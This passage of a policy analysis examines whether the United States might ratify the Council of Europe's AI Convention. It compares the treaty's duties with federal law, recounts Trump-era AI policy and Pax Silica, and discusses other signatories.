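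Parties can implement the Convention through "legislative, administrative or other measures", so the United States could rely partly on instructions to federal agencies. Rotenberg (2025) notes in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that the State Department emphasised how well the treaty matched White House guidance on federal AI use. The guidance then in force, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024, required agencies to assess and test AI systems that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" uses.

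The table compares some of the Convention's duties with federal measures that the United States could cite.

| Duty | Existing federal measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks (Article 16) | OMB guidance for agencies | A president can change or revoke it |
| Provide remedies (Article 14) | Judicial review of agency decisions and anti-discrimination laws | No general right to an explanation of an AI decision |
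| Protect privacy (Article 11) | Privacy Act of 1974, which covers many federal records | No comprehensive privacy law for companies |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 15) | Agency guidance and consumer protection law | No general federal disclosure law |
| Independent oversight (Article 26) | Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office | No body responsible for the Convention as a whole |

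The R Street Institute also identified the lack of a comprehensive privacy law as a possible gap. This gap matters less for ratification than it may seem, because the United States could choose other measures for private companies. The Convention would apply in full to federal agencies, but they already have a privacy statute.

Oversight would probably need more work. Article 26 allows a country to divide oversight among several existing bodies, so the United States would not have to create an AI regulator. Inspectors general already investigate federal agencies from within, and the Government Accountability Office audits them for Congress. Other Parties might still question whether these bodies are independent and powerful enough. The president can remove inspectors general, and the Government Accountability Office can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to stop using a system.

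The financial obligation is easier to manage. Under Article 23(7), the Committee of Ministers and the United States would jointly set the American contribution to the Conference of the Parties, and Congress would have to fund it.

Sceptical senators could find more to dispute in the rules on who controls the treaty. Under Article 23(8), the Committee of Ministers, in which the United States has no vote, can end its relations with a non-member Party over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. But under Article 28, amendments take effect only after all Parties have accepted them, so European governments could not add duties for the United States without its agreement.

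The United States could make a reasonable case for ratifying with few new statutes, especially if it used the federal reservation and relied on existing law for private companies. Its case would be stronger if Congress put the main safeguards for federal agencies into law, because compliance would then not depend on guidance that each new administration could rewrite.

### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

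The United States has already ratified one Council of Europe treaty on technology, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It helped draft that convention and signed it on 23 November 2001, the day it opened for signature. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in November 2003, the Senate approved it in August 2006, and the United States ratified it that September. The process took nearly five years under an administration that supported the treaty, whereas the Biden administration had less than five months left in office when it signed the AI Convention.

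Ratifying the cybercrime treaty also had a more obvious practical benefit, since it gave American prosecutors a way to pursue cases abroad. The treaty requires countries to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. The Bush administration told the Senate that the United States needed no new legislation to comply.

Where the cybercrime treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could make reservations. One limited its obligations on child sexual abuse material to what the Constitution allowed. Another used the treaty's federal clause, whose wording closely resembles that of Article 33 of the AI Convention. The AI Convention allows only the federal-clause reservation and relies on flexible wording to avoid other conflicts with American law.

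Joining the AI Convention would bring the United States mainly diplomatic benefits. The first Parties will write the rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties and must adopt them by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Hoxtell suggests that some countries may ratify to gain a say in these rules. American membership could also attract other countries. Rotenberg expects the United States to influence whether other observer states join, as it did with the cybercrime treaty, which had 76 Parties by early 2025.

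These arguments are less persuasive to the Senate than the prospect of help with criminal investigations. They also need a president who wants to make them, and Hoxtell, citing one interview, considers ratification under the Trump administration "highly unlikely".

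## The Trump administration's stance

The Trump administration appears to have made no public statement about the Convention by name, and it has not announced whether it will ratify the treaty. In late October 2026, 21 months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Dutch government's record of the treaty still listed the American signature and showed no renunciation. The administration's view of the Convention can therefore only be inferred from its wider policy, which is well documented and hostile to international rules on AI.

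### The review of treaties and organisations

On 4 February 2025, Trump ordered the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation and treaty the United States had joined and to identify those contrary to American interests. As a result of the review, Trump told agencies in a memorandum of 7 January 2026 to withdraw the United States from 66 bodies (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026).

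The list includes the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, but not the AI Convention, the Council of Europe itself or the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

The omission of the AI Convention does not show approval. The order covered treaties to which the United States "is a party", and the United States had only signed this one, so the State Department may never have considered it. The list is also not final, since Trump wrote that his review of further findings "remains ongoing".

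Some of the other bodies on the list work on subjects close to the Convention's, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance. The administration explained the withdrawals in general terms. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said that Trump had fought to protect American sovereignty and to make international engagements serve American interests. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) called the symbolic impact obvious but the practical impact harder to measure, because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies.

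That September, the United States formally notified the Council of Europe that it was leaving a second Council body, the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026), an Associated Press report. GRECO monitors how well governments meet the Council's anti-corruption standards. The United States had belonged to it since 2000, and only Russia and Belarus had left before. The administration was therefore willing to notify the Council when it wanted to end a commitment, but it apparently sent no such notice about the AI Convention.

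### AI policy since January 2025

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The revocation left the signature in place but removed part of the domestic policy behind it. Hoxtell notes that the Convention's rule on government contractors caused American negotiators little difficulty partly because it matched Biden's order.

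Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries endorsed. The statement had no legal force, so binding obligations alone cannot explain the refusal. The United Kingdom also declined, although it had signed the Convention five months earlier.

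The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, supports cooperation among like-minded nations but states that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. The bodies it names include the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, but not the Council of Europe. The plan recommends that the United States stay involved in such bodies and use its position to argue for approaches that favour innovation and reflect American values.

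Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Convention doesn't fit that description well, since each government applies it through its own laws. But the administration uses "global governance" as a term of abuse, and would probably give little weight to the difference.

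Kratsios repeated the rejection at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but this time the United States joined dozens of countries in endorsing the summit's voluntary closing declaration. India joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, the same month. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, promised an approach based on "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and said the United States would resist the reach of other countries' "burdensome regulations".

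The administration has also preferred voluntary commitments for AI companies and autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the pledge with the EU's power to fine the same companies. In November, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported that the United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and backed voluntary guidelines. The position on weapons is weaker evidence of a change under Trump, because the Biden administration also resisted a binding treaty.

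### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica best illustrates the kind of agreement the administration does want. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026), a timeline for a technology policy think tank, dates its launch to December 2025, when seven countries signed a founding declaration on securing the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. By August 2026, it had 25 signatories.

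On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release, describes two kinds of asset that the signatories agree to protect:

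- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes the ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms that the supply chains run on.

The two agreements would apply to different events. The San Francisco Declaration would apply if a foreign competitor stole the design of a chip-making machine, but it would not help someone whose claim was refused by a welfare office using a faulty AI system. The Convention would apply in that case.

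| | AI Convention | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI |
| Main concern | Harm that AI systems do to people | Theft, disruption and dependence on unreliable suppliers |
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Political commitment |
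| Follow-up | National oversight bodies, and reports to a Conference of the Parties | Five proposed working groups |

According to the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (ifeng, 2026), the Declaration creates neither a common list of controlled technologies nor a binding system of export restrictions. The founding declaration of 2025 was similarly loose. Its text, on a Lithuanian government website, uses phrases such as "we intend" and "we seek", whereas the Convention uses "Each Party shall". Such an agreement does not need Senate approval, and a government can stop cooperating without breaking international law.

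Pax Silica has no legal force, but it still matters because the United States can offer its partners money and access to technology. In March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

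The choice of partners also differs from that of the Biden administration, which saw the Convention as a way to build agreement among democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, but both can offer capital and energy. Four of the ten signatories have also signed the Convention: Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A separate Pax Silica text is closer to the Convention's subject. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity in June 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has posted what appears to be the same statement on its website, and it lists "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation" among its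 priorities. A government could sign this statement and still ratify the Convention, whose duties leave plenty of room for light regulation. But the statement shows that the administration will sign an international text on how to regulate AI if the text favours less regulation.

European governments have worried about being drawn into that policy. Before the San Francisco signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries feared losing their freedom to regulate and objected to vague definitions. They also disliked the American term "Super Intelligence", and the final text has a footnote explaining that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. The European Commission did not get its mandate in time for the ceremony, but American officials expected it to sign within days, as ifeng reported.

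### How likely is ratification?

Hoxtell bases the judgement that ratification under Trump is "highly unlikely" on a single interview on 3 July 2025 with a government participant in the negotiations, whose country the study does not name. The interviewee may have had inside knowledge of the American position or may have been a foreign official giving an impression of it, so the forecast would deserve limited weight on its own.

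The later AI Action Plan, Kratsios's speech at the UN, and the departures from the Venice Commission and GRECO all support it much better than the interview does.

One argument for ratification is that it would require few changes to American law. For private companies, the United States might cite voluntary measures such as the White House pledge of September 2026. The administration has also kept some Biden-era safeguards for AI in federal agencies, so it does not object to everything in the Convention.

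The administration could therefore ratify the Convention without changing much at home, but that alone gives it no reason to. It would have to report on its use of AI to a meeting of mostly European governments and accept the Convention's duty on equitable outcomes. The Action Plan, by contrast, recommends removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal government's main guidance on AI risk. The president would also have to work to win a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or defend a decision to avoid one. Ratification is highly unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a president more favorable to the Convention would still face the same choice about the Senate.

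### Why leave the signature in place?

No official has explained why the administration has not withdrawn the signature, so any answer is speculative. The simplest is that keeping it requires almost nothing of the United States. A signatory that has not ratified pays no contribution and submits no reports. The interim duty hardly limits American policy, and a formal letter withdrawing the signature would irritate allies who have signed and bring little practical gain.

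American governments often leave treaties signed but unratified. President Carter signed the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 1977 and the convention on discrimination against women in 1980. The United States has never ratified either, and Republican presidents who did not want to ratify them did not withdraw the signatures.

The two treaties whose signatures presidents have disowned both had determined opponents in the United States. The International Criminal Court could have tried American soldiers, and gun owners' groups had campaigned against the Arms Trade Treaty. Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting that he was withdrawing the US signature from the arms treaty. The AI Convention has attracted so little attention in the United States that a president would gain few supporters by rejecting it.

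Trump's first administration waited 27 months before announcing that it would disown the arms treaty, longer than the second had been in office by December 2026. The current administration may also reconsider its position on the Convention when the Convention enters into force or when the administration finishes its treaty review. The signature's survival so far is therefore poor evidence that the administration wants to keep it. While the signature stands, a later president can seek ratification without first reversing a formal rejection.

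### Canada, Japan and the other signatories

Other countries continued to sign after the change of administration. Canada and Japan, which had backed the American position on private companies, signed on 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris. Ten states signed between January 2025 and October 2026, matching the number of signatories on the opening day.

Seven of the ten were European, however, and the only non-European country to sign after Canada and Japan was Uruguay. Signing requires little of these countries for the same reasons that it requires little of the United States, so whether Canada and Japan ratify is a better test of American influence.

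Hoxtell expects the United States' absence to make the treaty less likely to gain international support, and warns that without major non-European countries it could become a purely European instrument with global aspirations. The pattern of signatures is consistent with this but does not prove it. Uruguay signed after the Council of Europe's AI committee reached out to Latin America and Africa, and countries such as Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea had shown interest in becoming observers. Some of them might have hesitated whatever the United States did, since governments everywhere had begun to talk more about competitiveness and security than about binding rules.

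Governments that hesitate also have other places to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN forum that will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, and China's ambitions to build alternative institutions.

So far, governments have not treated American initiatives and the Convention as rivals. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the Convention and the San Francisco Declaration. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU signed the founding Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026. It had ratified the Convention about six weeks earlier.

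Countries that join the Convention have the same duties whether or not the United States joins. They can also apply their laws to American companies that operate in their markets. The EU's declaration, for instance, covers any private company that places an AI system on the European market.

The United States' absence would matter more in the Conference of the Parties, whose first members will write its rules. Hoxtell expects EU countries to form the largest group among the early Parties, which would let them press for fuller reporting and a larger role for civil society. If the United States stays out, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom would be the main countries arguing for a lighter approach, and they will have a vote only if they ratify.
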